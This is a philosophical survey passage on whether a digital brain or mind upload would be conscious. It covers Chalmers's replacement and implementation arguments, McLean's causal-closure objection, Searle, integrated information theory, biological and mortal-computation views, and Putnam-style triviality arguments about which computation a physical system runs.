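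Chalmers replies to objections of this kind that if silicon cannot do a neuron's job, then no silicon system has the brain's functional organisation, and his principle does not apply to silicon. Mogensen agrees that the principle is conditional and would be true even if only neurons could have the right organisation. But this reply does not help the patient who wants a digital brain, because she needs a digital device that can do a neuron's job, as well as a principle about what would follow if one existed.

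McLean's difficulties are worst in the middle of the series, where chips have to exchange chemicals with living cells. A complete simulation has no living cells, so it might be possible even if the intermediate stages are not. But then there would be no Joe, the intermediate case that the argument depends on. Chalmers thinks that a technical obstacle, such as a lack of space in the skull, should not affect a question of principle. That seems right for a lack of space, but it is less clear if the laws of nature rule out every small device that could do the job.

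Even if the argument succeeds, it shows that Robot's experiences are exactly like the man's, not that Robot is the man. Engineers could build a second Robot from scratch with the same organisation, and Kellett's question about who is who would apply to it.

### From chips to any computer

Robot has a separate chip for every neuron. An ordinary computer running a simulation has nothing of the kind, so Chalmers needs a further argument to get from Robot to programs in general. He gives it in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, where he defends computational sufficiency, the claim that the right computation is enough for a mind:

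1. A person's mental properties, apart from those that depend on the surroundings, depend only on the pattern in which the parts of the brain affect one another.
2. A computation can specify any such pattern.
3. Any physical system that implements this computation has the same pattern.
4. So any system that implements it has the same mental properties.

For experiences, premise 1 comes from the replacement argument. For beliefs, learning and perception, it comes from functionalism, since Chalmers thinks these states are defined by the role they play. The exception for surroundings covers states such as knowledge, because the patient can know that it is raining only if it is raining, whatever her brain is doing.

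A small case illustrates Premise 2. Suppose three neurons can each fire or stay silent. Together they have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states, and a table can show which state follows each of the eight. For a whole brain, the table would be impossibly long, but one can give a separate rule for each neuron instead. This works as long as each part has only finitely many states that make a difference to the others, which Chalmers thinks is likely because biological systems are noisy.

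Premise 3 contains what the thesis adds to the replacement argument. A program is only a text, and Searle argues that no text can be enough for a mind. Chalmers agrees about the text. But when a machine runs the program, its circuits and voltages affect one another, and he argues that the machine implements the computation only if its physical states cause one another in the pattern the computation specifies. If he is right, the simulated brain has the original's causal pattern in the same sense that Robot has it. He can then explain why a simulated storm is not a storm. A storm needs wind and water by definition, while a mind, if premise 1 is true, needs only the causal pattern.

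The same reasoning implies that some strange systems have minds. Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron with a demon who does its work, then repeatedly having one demon take over the work of two, until a single demon is left, updating marks on paper. He accepts that the whole system would still have the original person's experiences, though the demon would not share them. Some readers will take this as a reason to reject a premise.

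*Conscious Entities* raises a doubt about premise 3. In a brain, one event directly causes another, whereas a program raises one flag to represent the first event and then another to represent the second, so the first flag does not directly cause the second. O'Brien answers that the physical state representing the first flag is one cause of the state representing the second, so the causal chain is there. But the chain also runs through a processor that handles every other simulated neuron, and nothing in the brain corresponds to that. Someone could therefore accept Robot and still reject the simulation.

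### Is there a simple program in the brain?

McLean (2024), in *Is the mind a program?*, argues that the brain has no level of description at which a manageable program captures the mind. He is arguing against the practical version of computational functionalism, which holds that a coarse simulation is enough to reproduce the brain's experience, and he specifies that the simulation must run in real time on a computer on Earth. He deals with the theoretical version separately.

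The practical version needs a description of the brain that is simple enough to run, includes everything that makes a difference to experience, and is "causally closed", meaning that one can predict its later states from its earlier ones without looking at finer details. A computer chip has a causally closed description, since the charges in its transistors determine what it does next, whatever paths the individual electrons take.

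McLean doubts that evolution would have given the brain such a level. Engineers separate software from hardware so that many different machines can run the same program, but a brain only has to run its own mind. The separation also wastes energy. He reports that computers with a closer relationship between hardware and software can be 10,000 times more efficient than ordinary processors. He thinks natural selection adds features the way a hurried programmer does, by changing a few lines wherever it is easiest, until everything depends on everything else.

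His main example is ATP, which supplies cells with energy. It also carries signals between brain cells, and it breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits firing and makes us sleepy. A model that includes only the firing of neurons would miss these effects. If we add ATP, we also have to add whatever affects its movement, such as temperature and electric fields, and the program soon becomes too big to run. The extreme case is a simulation of every atom, and McLean estimates in *Two flavors of computational functionalism* that each step would take about 10⁷⁵ operations, even with approximate methods.

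One reader on LessWrong pointed out that nothing interesting is perfectly closed, and gave the example of his own laptop, which had a wiring fault that affected its behaviour. McLean agreed that closure comes in degrees. Another reader suggested that fluctuations in ATP might just be errors that the brain has enough redundancy to absorb, and that McLean needed a mechanism with a *major* role in the brain's computations. McLean answered that with so many candidates, at least one probably has such a role. A third reader objected that a simulation which fails to reproduce a person's exact experience might still have some experience. McLean accepted this and said he was arguing only about whether the simulation would have the same experience as the person.

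The longest exchange, under the later essay, was about randomness. Some algorithms use random numbers to estimate an answer. If the exact answer is 8, one run may give 7.98 and another 8.01. A commenter imagined taking the random numbers from a wind gauge. Reproducing a particular run would require simulating the atmosphere, but the same algorithm can run on any source of random numbers. He thought much of the fine detail in the brain might play the same role as the wind.

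McLean replied that he was worried about details with a systematic effect. Suppose that temperatures in the brain vary between 38 and 39 degrees. If a simulation works with a constant 38.5 degrees, or with random values in that range, the exact temperatures don't matter. If it works only with the exact pattern of heat in a particular brain, it has to include that pattern. It takes neuroscience to find out which is true of temperature, ATP and the rest, and a long list of things that might matter does not settle it.

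The commenter also imagined a stray connection in his brain that makes him think of the Red Army once every five years or so when he is thinking about bananas. A simulation without this connection would fail to predict some of his thoughts, but he was confident that it would still be him. If he is right, a description can preserve a person without being causally closed in McLean's strict sense.

If McLean is right, the patient should refuse a digital brain that models only the firing of her neurons. This is not an objection to weak computationalism, because Marchal's doctor can add ATP to the model, then whatever affects ATP, and so on down to the particles. McLean's argument does not apply to the journey to Washington either, because the traveller's new body consists of real molecules. To refute weak computationalism, he would have to show that the atomic simulation also fails. He has a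 different argument for that, which depends on whether there is any objective fact about which program a physical system is running.

### Functionalists who say no to digital minds

Bare functionalism, as Schwitzgebel describes it, does not imply that a digital computer with the right program could be conscious, so more detail does not help against a bare functionalist.

Such a functionalist may insist on concrete effects in the world. Schwitzgebel uses the example of poison, which we can define as something that tends to sicken people who swallow it. A simulated poison has no tendency to sicken anyone, so it is not poison, however detailed the simulation. If pain is partly a tendency to scream and pull away, one can argue in the same way that O'Brien's simulated woman is not in pain. A commenter on *Conscious Entities* replies to such worries that people have vivid dreams while their bodies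 are completely still. But a sleeper, unlike the simulated woman, still has a body that can scream.

The patient with a digital brain meets this requirement, because she can scream with her own lungs. A more serious objection comes from a functionalist who thinks that some of the causal relations inside a mind are not computational. On Piccinini's account, a process is a computation only if it works with variables, such as 0s and 1s, for which the physical material is irrelevant. If some of the relations that matter to her mind are not computational in this sense, no program, however detailed, is enough to reproduce them.

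She has less reason to worry about the difference between digital and analogue computation. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post suggests that the two views amount to the same thing, because a digital computer can approximate an analogue one as closely as we like. Chalmers's point about noise supports this.

Schwitzgebel claims that a functionalist can consistently believe that a mind involves non-computational relations, not that it does involve them. He adds that anyone who finds this an unnatural form of functionalism needs an argument. Replacing neurons with chips would provide one, but only for someone who accepts that the chips are possible and that Joe could not be so wrong.

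## Why do some physicalists say that the physical implementation matters?

A physicalist may be willing to enter the scanner in Helsinki but refuse to continue as a program, because she thinks a computer would lack some physical feature her mind depends on. Searle thinks this feature is a set of biological powers that neuroscientists have yet to identify. Others think it is the way a system's parts act on one another, metabolism, or the brain's dependence on its own particular material. Some of these answers would let her accept a silicon brain, while one casts doubt even on the traveller who arrives in Washington in a body of flesh.

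### Searle and the powers of the brain

Searle (1980) imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the book to choose which symbols to send back, going only by their shapes. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same rules as a program does nothing that he doesn't do, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. He also gives a version in which the man simulates the brain itself. The man now opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and Searle thinks that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

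Searle's positive view, which he calls biological naturalism, is that brains cause consciousness in the way that stomachs cause digestion. Other things might cause it too, but they would need causal powers equal to the brain's. He argues that a program can't supply those powers, because it can run on almost anything, including a man following rules in a book.

The traveller who steps out in Washington has an ordinary brain with all its powers, so Searle has no reason to doubt that he is conscious. If the staff loaded the scan into a computer instead, then on Searle's view running it would not produce a conscious person.

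Computationalists reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand. But if we asked him in English whether he understood Chinese, he would say no, and if we asked in Chinese, the answer would be yes. His ignorance is evidence only about the one who answers in English. Chalmers says much the same about his single demon, who runs a whole simulated brain without sharing its experiences.

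Searle also never says which powers matter. If we don't know which powers of neurons produce experience, we can't be sure that a computer lacks them. A program may be only a text, but a machine running it has physical powers. To say whether they are the right ones, a physicalist has to be more specific than Searle was.

### Integrated information theory

The most specific proposal is the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), which starts from experience and works back to the brain. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) list five features that they think every experience has: it exists, has structure, is specific, is unified, and has definite borders. For each feature, IIT names a property that a physical system must have to be conscious. For instance, experience exists for the one who has it, so the system must have causal power over itself and not only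 over other things, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains.

The most important requirement here is unity. Two lamps that update once a second can be wired in different ways. In one arrangement, each lamp copies what the other was doing a second ago. In another, each lamp repeats its own last state. If we cut every wire between the lamps and feed random signals into the loose ends, the first pair starts to behave randomly, while the second pair carries on as before because no wires ran between them. IIT measures this kind of loss with a quantity called φ (phi). The first pair counts as one thing because its φ is above zero, and the second counts as two separate lamps because its φ is zero.

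The pair also has a φ of zero if influence runs in only one direction. If A blinks on its own schedule and B copies A, then B has no effect on A, so nothing is lost when we cut the connection from B to A.

A complex is a set of parts that is more integrated than any overlapping set, and only complexes are conscious. How conscious a complex is, and what its experience is like, depends on its "cause-effect structure", meaning all the ways its parts, individually and in combination, constrain the past and future of the whole.

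Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, use this to show how a computer can simulate a system without sharing its structure. The revised text of *Only what exists can cause* (2022) gives the sizes for one example. The simulated system has four logic gates, P, Q, R and S. Each is on or off, giving the system sixteen possible states, and the wiring determines which state follows which. The computer has 117 gates and a stored program that makes it simulate the four. The simulated states follow the same sequence as the states of the four gates.

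| | The four gates | The computer simulating them |
|---|---|---|
| Number of logic gates | 4 | 117 |
| φ of the whole system | above 0 | 0 |
| What counts as one thing | all four gates together | small parts, such as memory registers and the clock |
| Does the structure depend on what the system is doing the work of? | it is the structure of P, Q, R and S | no, it stays the same whatever the computer simulates |

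A system of 117 connected gates can have a φ of zero even though a system of four has more. A computer's clock typically drives the other circuits but receives no input from them, just as A drives B in the lamp example, and one such one-way link is enough to reduce the φ of the whole to zero. The computer still contains small integrated circuits, such as a register that stores a bit. Each has a tiny structure of its own, which depends on how the register is built and not on whether the bit represents gate P or part of a tax return.

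According to *Only what exists can cause*, the result does not depend on the size of the computer or of the system it simulates. The argument does not cover quantum computers or neuromorphic ones, whose circuits are laid out like networks of neurons. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, possibly by simulating our neurons, without having our experience.

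According to IIT, the traveller in flesh is therefore conscious, because his neurons act on one another as they did in Helsinki. A simulation of him on an ordinary computer would talk as he does, but it would not be a single subject, only many registers and clocks with almost no experience each. Tononi and Koch compare it to a simulated star, which does not bend the space around the computer. IIT does not rule out conscious silicon, though. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. A patient who believed in IIT should therefore ask the doctor how the artificial brain is wired, and wouldn't need to care what it is made of.

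Searle does not accept IIT as an account of the causal powers he left unspecified. *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (2020) recounts his objection that information exists only for somebody who interprets it, whereas a person is conscious regardless of how anyone else interprets her. Koch and Tononi reply that integrated information, as they define it, consists of the differences that parts of a system make to the system itself, with or without an observer.

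### Is IIT right about the computer?

Chalmers could say that the computer does share the structure of the four gates if we consider only the four memory cells that stand for P, Q, R and S, and only at the moments when the computer has finished a round of its calculation. If the cell for P had been on instead of off, the four cells would have ended the next round just as the real gates would have. Chalmers thinks this kind of causal pattern is enough for a mind.

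IIT's defenders accept that one can find this pattern but deny that it counts. On their view, a conscious system has one set of borders and one level of detail, so we can't pick out four cells and ignore everything that happens between rounds. The 117-gate computer would therefore not persuade a computationalist who rejects the theory. It shows that a perfect simulation can lack consciousness *if* consciousness is structure of IIT's kind. Whether it is depends on the step from the five features of experience to the physical requirements, which is open to doubt. For example, one could agree that experience is unified but think that a program is unified enough.

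Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, objected to the theory on different grounds. He pointed out that a large enough grid of simple logic gates, doing nothing intelligent, would score higher than a human brain, and Tononi accepted this consequence. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson compares IIT to a new thermometer that shows boiling water to be colder than ice. We test thermometers on cases where we already know the answer, and he thinks we should reject IIT because it fails such a test. The objection doesn't directly concern the simulated traveller, since we don't know the answer in that case. But we have less reason to trust a theory on doubtful cases if it gets clear ones wrong.

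Critics also use the unfolding argument to conclude that IIT is either false or untestable. Engineers can replace a network that contains loops with a longer chain of parts that has no loops and gives the same outputs for the same inputs over any fixed number of steps. IIT assigns the chain a φ of zero, so the theory implies that the network is conscious and the chain isn't, although both would answer every question in the same way.

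That is a fair complaint about any experiment that relies on reports, but computationalists can't press it very hard. They think the simulated traveller is conscious, and his reports can't confirm this either. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that the dispute will turn on which theory better explains consciousness in human beings. For example, the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, but Tononi and Koch think that only the cortex gives rise to consciousness. IIT might explain why, because it looks at how the neurons are connected. But a computationalist can look for an explanation in what the two regions compute, so this evidence doesn't settle the dispute.

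The computationalist's best reply is probably the gradual replacement of neurons, which *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses against IIT in several variations. IIT accepts silicon neurons with the right wiring, so the problem arises only after the neurons have been replaced. Suppose that engineers take a working silicon brain and transfer the job of one chip after another to a single shared processor. According to IIT, at some point the brain stops being one complex and the person loses her experience, yet she continues to praise the view from her window. Anyone who found Joe's mistake at the basketball game incredible will find this at least as hard to believe.

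### Metabolism and living brains

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith starts from the conditions inside cells. The chemistry that keeps a cell alive happens at the scale of nanometres, in water, where water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second. The parts that do work such as building proteins are subject to forces much stronger than any they can exert. They work by slightly biasing random motion, so that a useful result emerges from a vast number of mostly pointless changes. He thinks that people who find it obvious that matter couldn't feel anything are wrongly picturing it as cogs and levers.

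Even bacteria use this chemistry to keep themselves going. *E. coli* compares the chemicals around it with those of a few seconds ago. It swims straight on if conditions are improving, and tumbles and sets off in a random direction if they are getting worse. A digital camera also senses and computes, but nothing it senses helps to keep it in existence. On Godfrey-Smith's view, living activity creates a minimal self, with a boundary to maintain and outcomes to seek or avoid. He doesn't claim that bacteria feel anything. He thinks subjective experience came with the richer sensing and action of animals, but that it is the experience of a living self of this kind. Elsewhere he adds a second requirement, large-scale electrical dynamics, which are rhythms that spread through the whole brain and are distinct from the signals passed from one cell to the next.

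Unlike Searle, he thinks that a computer can really learn, perceive and remember, in a broad sense of the words, though it does so differently from us. He considers himself a kind of functionalist, but he argues that the usual functionalist description of a mind leaves out finer details that matter. In the brain, one can't cleanly separate processing information from staying alive. Nitric oxide, for example, affects how connections between neurons change, and it passes between neurons, blood vessels and supporting cells. A neuron's own activity also changes it, so it responds differently each time a stimulus is repeated, whereas engineers take great care to prevent this in computer components.

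This gives Godfrey-Smith an answer to Chalmers's switch between a brain circuit and its silicon backup. Chalmers assumes that the two do the same job, but Godfrey-Smith replies that they can't do exactly the same one. Their timing would differ, and so would the way their responses vary from one occasion to the next, and at some level of detail the patient would think and behave differently. He concludes only that we don't have to say the silicon patient's experience is like ours, not that she feels nothing.

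The traveller rebuilt from organic material is alive and has the fine-grained functions as well as the coarse ones. Godfrey-Smith concludes only that we have no reason to think an ordinary computer running a program could have experience relevantly similar to a human being's. He allows that other artificial systems could, but their makers would have to build something with living activity, which people who write software aren't trying to do.

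A computationalist can accept nearly all of this and ask for a better simulation. If nitric oxide matters, the program can track it. If neurons change with use, the simulated ones can change by the same amounts. If Chalmers is right about noise, the simulation doesn't have to match the brain exactly. This is a good reply to the argument about the switch, which concerns silicon devices that are cruder than the neurons they replace. It doesn't address the idea that experience belongs to something that is really keeping itself alive.

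The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, reaches a similar view through the theory of computation. He borrows Searle's label, "biological naturalism", but ties it to life. He proposes that only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and that life need not be based on carbon. He suspects that many people expect machines to become conscious because intelligence and consciousness go together in humans, and we assume the same of anything that talks.

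Seth points out that a brain may do things that are not computations in Turing's sense. Some processes involve continuous quantities, chance, or unlimited sensitivity to starting conditions, and a digital computer can only approximate them. His examples from the brain include electromagnetic fields and neurotransmitters that drift freely between cells. Other processes, such as digestion and metabolism, need particular material properties. His arguments are compatible with the thesis that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system can compute, which he regards as a conjecture. He is not convinced by the bolder thesis that a Turing machine can compute anything that a physical system *does*.

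The approximations are the weaker part of Seth's case. Computers routinely simulate continuous and random processes, and Chalmers's point about noise applies here too. Seth says that brains *might* perform these functions, so a patient would need evidence that her experience depends on one of them and that a close approximation would not preserve it.

His remark about timing is harder to dismiss. A Turing machine's computation consists of steps in a certain order, and it is the same computation whether the next step comes after a nanosecond or a century. Suppose that the staff in Washington run the simulated traveller for one step every morning. A computationalist has to say that he would have ordinary experiences, extremely slowly, and would notice nothing unusual. As with the journey that included a year in storage, a gap between two steps leaves no trace in his diary. A physicalist who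 thinks that a brain's timing matters can accept the year in storage, because the traveller's new brain runs at normal speed afterwards, but still find it incredible that anyone would feel a headache that took ten million years. The computationalist replies that the simulation represents the timing correctly, so that simulated signals arrive at the right simulated moments, and the two disagree about whether that is enough.

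Like Godfrey-Smith, Seth predicts that in Helsinki flesh would pass and ordinary software would very probably fail. He thinks a conscious artefact becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things, and he doesn't claim to have shown that one is impossible.

Ned Block is more cautious about which side is right. In a 2025 article, *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, he distinguishes the computational roles that mental states play from the biological mechanisms that carry out those roles in us, and argues that most theories of consciousness overlook the mechanisms. If the roles matter most, a sophisticated program is a good candidate for consciousness and a simple animal is a poor one. If the mechanisms matter most, the reverse is true, because a simple animal may share our kind of electrical and chemical signalling while doing very little with it.

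Ordinary evidence doesn't help much in deciding between Block's roles and mechanisms. Every human being who has reported an experience had both, so we can't tell from the reports which was responsible. The traveller in flesh also has both. A computationalist can say that the roles explain what people say and do, and that we shouldn't add a further requirement without a reason. Block can answer that we would routinely look at the mechanism for any other biological phenomenon.

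### Computation that dies with its machine

Other theorists agree that the brain computes but deny that anyone could move the computation elsewhere. Imagine a batch of cheap analogue chips, no two of which are quite alike. Each learns to recognise handwriting by adjusting its connections, and comes to rely on its own defects. If we copy one chip's settings into another, the second chip produces nonsense, and when the first chip breaks, what it learned is lost. The philosopher Wang (2026), in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, calls this "mortal computation", a term taken from Ororbia and Friston. Ordinary software is immortal by comparison, because any number of machines can run it.

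Wang lists three features of mortal computation and finds each of them in consciousness:

- It is dissipative, meaning that it needs a constant supply of energy to keep its organisation. In deep anaesthesia and coma, the brain's energy use drops markedly.
- It is idiosyncratic, because each system's history has shaped it in a way that nothing else shares. An experience, likewise, always belongs to one particular subject.
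- It degrades. Consciousness is fragile, and it fades in sleep, dementia and death.

He argues that this poses a dilemma for people who want to upload their minds. If the upload isn't conscious, there is no point in continuing as one. If it is conscious, it must also have these three features, so its consciousness is its own and not the patient's.

The lists match less closely than they seem to. A laptop also uses energy, gives off heat and eventually wears out, so the first and third features don't distinguish it from a brain unless we add that the brain uses its energy to maintain itself. The drop in energy use under anaesthesia fits this view, but a computationalist would expect it too, because a brain that computes less needs less energy.

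The argument from idiosyncrasy is more interesting, but it proves less than Wang needs. The second chip failed because it had different defects. A copy that reproduced the defects along with the settings would have recognised handwriting well, and so would a simulation that included the defects. Mortal computation is a serious obstacle to moving a mind onto hardware designed for another purpose, but it doesn't rule out a copier that works at the level of molecules.

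Wang also considers the objection that our brains replace their own molecules all the time, and nobody thinks this kills us. He replies that a living brain makes these changes itself and so maintains the conditions of its own consciousness, whereas in an upload engineers do the work from outside and the original process of self-maintenance ends. By this standard, the traveller rebuilt in flesh does not survive either, because a machine in Washington, not his own brain, rebuilt him. The man who steps out is presumably conscious, but he is a new person. A computationalist will ask why it should matter who carried out the repair if the result is the same down to the molecule. If a surgeon restored a few of Wang's neurons after a stroke, he would probably think he had survived.

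Milinkovic and Aru's *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* argues for "biological computationalism." They argue that a brain's computation can't be separated from the material that carries it out, the way a program can be separated from a laptop, because molecular processes and the activity of whole networks constantly shape each other. This is close to McLean's argument that the brain has no neat software level, and weak computationalism can accommodate it in the same way, by describing the computation at the level of molecules. The two views conflict only if a machine must physically have this interaction between scales, and not just calculate it, to be conscious.

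### Does it make a difference?

Computationalists often give the same reply to all of these views. If a physical feature affects how the brain works, we can add it to the simulation. If it doesn't, it has no effect on anything the person does, says or remembers, and it is hard to see why her mind should depend on it.

All of these views deny or doubt that a program on an ordinary computer would have the traveller's experience. As the table shows, they disagree about what would have to change for a machine to have it.

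| View | What the program lacks | The traveller in flesh | A silicon brain with one chip per neuron | Would a more detailed program help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | The brain's causal powers | Conscious | Perhaps, if silicon has the powers | No |
| Integrated information theory | A unified causal structure in the hardware | Conscious | Yes, if the chips are connected as neurons are | No |
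| Godfrey-Smith | Living activity and its fine-grained functions | Conscious | No reason to expect experience like ours | With the functions, but not with being alive |
| Seth | Life, and perhaps processes that are not computations | Conscious | Unlikely, unless it is also alive | With what a computer can approximate |
| Wang | Self-maintenance and a history of its own | Conscious, but apparently someone new | If conscious, someone new | No |

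The first half of the dilemma fully answers anyone whose only objection is that the simulation leaves something out. Nitric oxide, changes in a neuron after use and the drift of neurotransmitters all affect what the brain does next, and a program can include those effects. This answer assumes that a computer can calculate them closely enough. If Seth is right that some of what brains do cannot be computed, and if experience depends on those processes, then programmers cannot add what is missing.

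For the other complaints, adding a feature to the program does not give it to the machine. Suppose that the simulation tracks the metabolism of every cell, and that the simulated cells run out of sugar. The program will correctly calculate that they die, but the computer will keep running, and an engineer can restart the simulation from the day before. A living cell whose metabolism stops falls apart, and there is no machine underneath that carries on. If experience belongs to things that have to keep themselves in existence, adding more molecules to the program does not remove this difference.

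The computationalist may say that this difference doesn't affect the simulated person, who worries about starving just as she would have in the flesh. That moves the argument to the second half of the dilemma, where a feature that "makes no difference" might make none to behaviour, or none to anything at all. The structure IIT requires makes no difference to behaviour, since a computer with another structure can behave the same way. But it is a matter of which parts of the machine act on which, and an engineer could check it with a voltmeter. To "include" this structure, she would have to rebuild the hardware. Under IIT, some digital brains are therefore acceptable and others that run the same program are not, whereas on Marchal's assumption the engineers can use any design they like below the substitution level.

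Defenders of IIT can also explain why evolution would have produced a feature that behaviour doesn't strictly require. A system with loops can do the same job with fewer parts. The computer needed 117 gates to do the work of four. According to *Only what exists can cause*, experiments with simulated organisms illustrate how natural selection may favour highly integrated brains. This structure helps an animal because its brain has to fit inside a skull and be supplied with energy, even if a large enough computer could manage without it.

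The second half of the dilemma still has some force against all these views. Like the simulated woman who rejects the banana theory, a simulated traveller without experience would be as sure of having it as we are, so whatever he lacks isn't needed to produce that conviction. An opponent can accept this without contradiction, but then she can't point to anything in her own thoughts about her experience that depends on the special feature. She has to rest her case on a general theory of consciousness, which IIT offers, whereas Searle offers an analogy with digestion.

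One argument tries to use the first half of the dilemma against the computationalist. Suppose that consciousness affects how a brain changes from one moment to the next. Engineers design and test processors to follow only the logic of their circuits, and they suppress anything that would cause a deviation. Consciousness would then have no room to affect what a computer does. A computationalist can accept this description of processors and reject the conclusion. If being conscious is a matter of running the right program, then consciousness has its effects through the program, which the processor carries out by following its instructions faithfully. The argument works only for someone who already thinks consciousness is something over and above the computation, with effects that would show up as errors.

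Both halves of the dilemma assume that running the traveller's program is a fact about the computer, like its weight. Lerchner's 2026 preprint *The Abstraction Fallacy* has the subtitle *Why AI can simulate but not instantiate consciousness*, and one way to defend that claim is to say that a computation is only our description of what some circuits are doing. If so, a program can't produce experience any more than a weather map can produce rain, and it makes no sense to ask how much detail the program should include. To reply, a computationalist needs to find structure in the machine that exists whether or not anybody describes it. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) has a subtitle describing such a move, from "observer-relative maps" to "observer-independent structures".

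## What makes a physical system run one computation rather than another?

The doctor's offer of a digital brain makes sense only if there is a fact about which computation a brain or device is running. Some philosophers think there is no such fact, because almost any object counts as running almost any program if we can describe the object however we like.

Hilary Putnam argued for a version of this in 1988. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, gives Putnam's result as the theorem that every ordinary open system is a realisation of every abstract finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a table of rules for moving between them. Searle similarly thinks one could interpret the movements of the molecules in the wall behind him as running WordStar, an old word processor. If Putnam and Searle are right, a rock has the same functional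 organisation as a human being, and a computationalist has to say that it has the same mind.

### A clock that runs a traffic light

Putnam's method is easy to try on a small machine, such as a pedestrian crossing controller that has three states and changes state once a minute. If somebody presses the button while the light is red, the light stays red for another minute.

| State now | Next state if nobody presses | Next state if somebody presses |
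|---|---|---|
| Green | Amber | Amber |
| Amber | Red | Red |
| Red | Green | Red |

Suppose that nobody presses the button between 12:00 and 12:05. We can then match the controller's states with the readings of a clock in a shop across the road:

| Clock | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Green | Amber | Red | Green | Amber | Red |

If 12:00 and 12:03 stand for green, 12:01 and 12:04 for amber, and 12:02 and 12:05 for red, then the clock goes through the same sequence of states as the controller, and by this standard it has run the controller's program.

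The trick works for any object that never returns to an earlier state, because each of its states then occurs at only one moment. We let the object's state *t* minutes after the start stand for the machine's state after *t* steps, with the number of steps rounded down to a whole number. Stoica (2023) uses this mapping in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* to give a short version of Putnam's proof. The machine can be as complicated as we like, so forty successive states of a rock could stand for the states of a chess program during a game.

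The mapping leaves out the button. If somebody had pressed it at 12:02, the real controller would still have been red at 12:03, but the clock would have moved on to a reading that stands for green. We also learn nothing new from the mapping, because we had to work out what the controller did before we could write the mapping down, and we used the clock only for its six different readings.

### What the machine would have done

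A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in other circumstances, such as what the controller would have done if somebody had pressed the button. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) argues that Putnam's proof fails and that we need a better account of implementation. On his account, a system implements a computation only if it goes through the right states in the actual run and would have gone through the right states in other cases.

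This rules out the clock, but Chalmers noticed that a small addition brings the problem back. Put a dial with three positions next to the clock and leave it alone. We can now interpret the clock and the dial together:

| Dial | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | Green | Amber | Red | Green |
| Position 2 | Amber | Red | Green | Amber |
| Position 3 | Red | Green | Amber | Red |

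The dial is at position 1. If it had been at position 3, the pair would have started at red and gone on to green, as the controller would have done. A bigger dial can also handle the button if we fix the presses in advance. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways of pressing or not pressing over five minutes, and three possible starting colours, so a dial with 96 positions covers every combination, even though nothing in the shop window is controlling a crossing.

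Chalmers's solution is to require that the states have parts. The controller might store the colour in two memory cells and the button press in a third, with a rule for how each cell's next value depends on the present values of all three. He calls a computation described in this way a combinatorial-state automaton. A physical system implements one if it meets four conditions, which Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, sets out roughly as follows:

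1. Each physical state stands for at most one state of the computation.
2. If the system were in any physical state that stands for a state of the computation, it would go on to one that stands for the correct next state.
3. Each state of the computation is a list of values, one for each part.
4. The value of each part depends on a different region of space.

The clock and dial fail the last condition because we would have to read all three memory cells' values off the same hands and dial, whereas the real controller has separate hardware for each cell. The patient's digital brain would pass, since it stores each simulated neuron's state in a separate part of memory.

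Mallah shows that separate regions are still not enough. Suppose a kitchen scale has four weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grams, each with its own spot on the pan. Each weight's presence or absence stands for a 1 or a 0, so together they represent a binary number from 0 to 15. The pointer shows the total, and we read it as "prime" at 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 or 13 and as "not prime" otherwise. The scale gives the right answer for all sixteen numbers, including those we never try, and the parts are all in different places. But the scale only adds up weights, and whoever wrote the mapping had to work out which numbers are prime.

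The problem is that the pointer carries too much information. If it is at 7, we can tell exactly which weights are on the pan, whereas the answer "prime" leaves six possibilities open. Mallah therefore adds two rules:

- The physical state that stands for a part's present value must not reveal the earlier values that produced it, except as far as the present value itself does.
- The physical state that stands for one part must not reveal the present values of the other parts.

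The first rule excludes the scale, and both exclude the clock and dial. Mallah admits that the rules are too strict in places, and he adds several exceptions for systems that plainly do compute. For example, the voltage in a real circuit may carry a faint trace of earlier inputs. He allows us to ignore such traces if each value of a part corresponds to a continuous range of voltages. This exception doesn't cover the scale, because the positions that stand for "prime" are scattered along the pointer's path.

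The repair therefore looks possible but untidy. It excludes the obvious frauds, and nobody has shown that it excludes all of them.

### How many counterfactuals are enough?

Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, thinks the repair is a mistake. He holds that a system performs a computation if there is any mapping on which it goes through the right states in the right order. He argues that no physical device fully satisfies the counterfactual condition. An abstract Turing machine for addition can add numbers of any length, while a pocket calculator may stop at six digits. Since every real device handles only finitely many inputs, he sees no principled way to set how many it must handle, and a single run on a single input is just the smallest case.

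Mark Bishop uses the same gap in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) to defend a more modest claim than Putnam's. He argues that, over a limited period, every open system implements the *trace* of a program, which is the sequence of states the program passes through when it runs. Schweizer reports that Bishop has also extended the method to any finite set of counterfactuals chosen in advance, much as the larger dial covers 96 cases.

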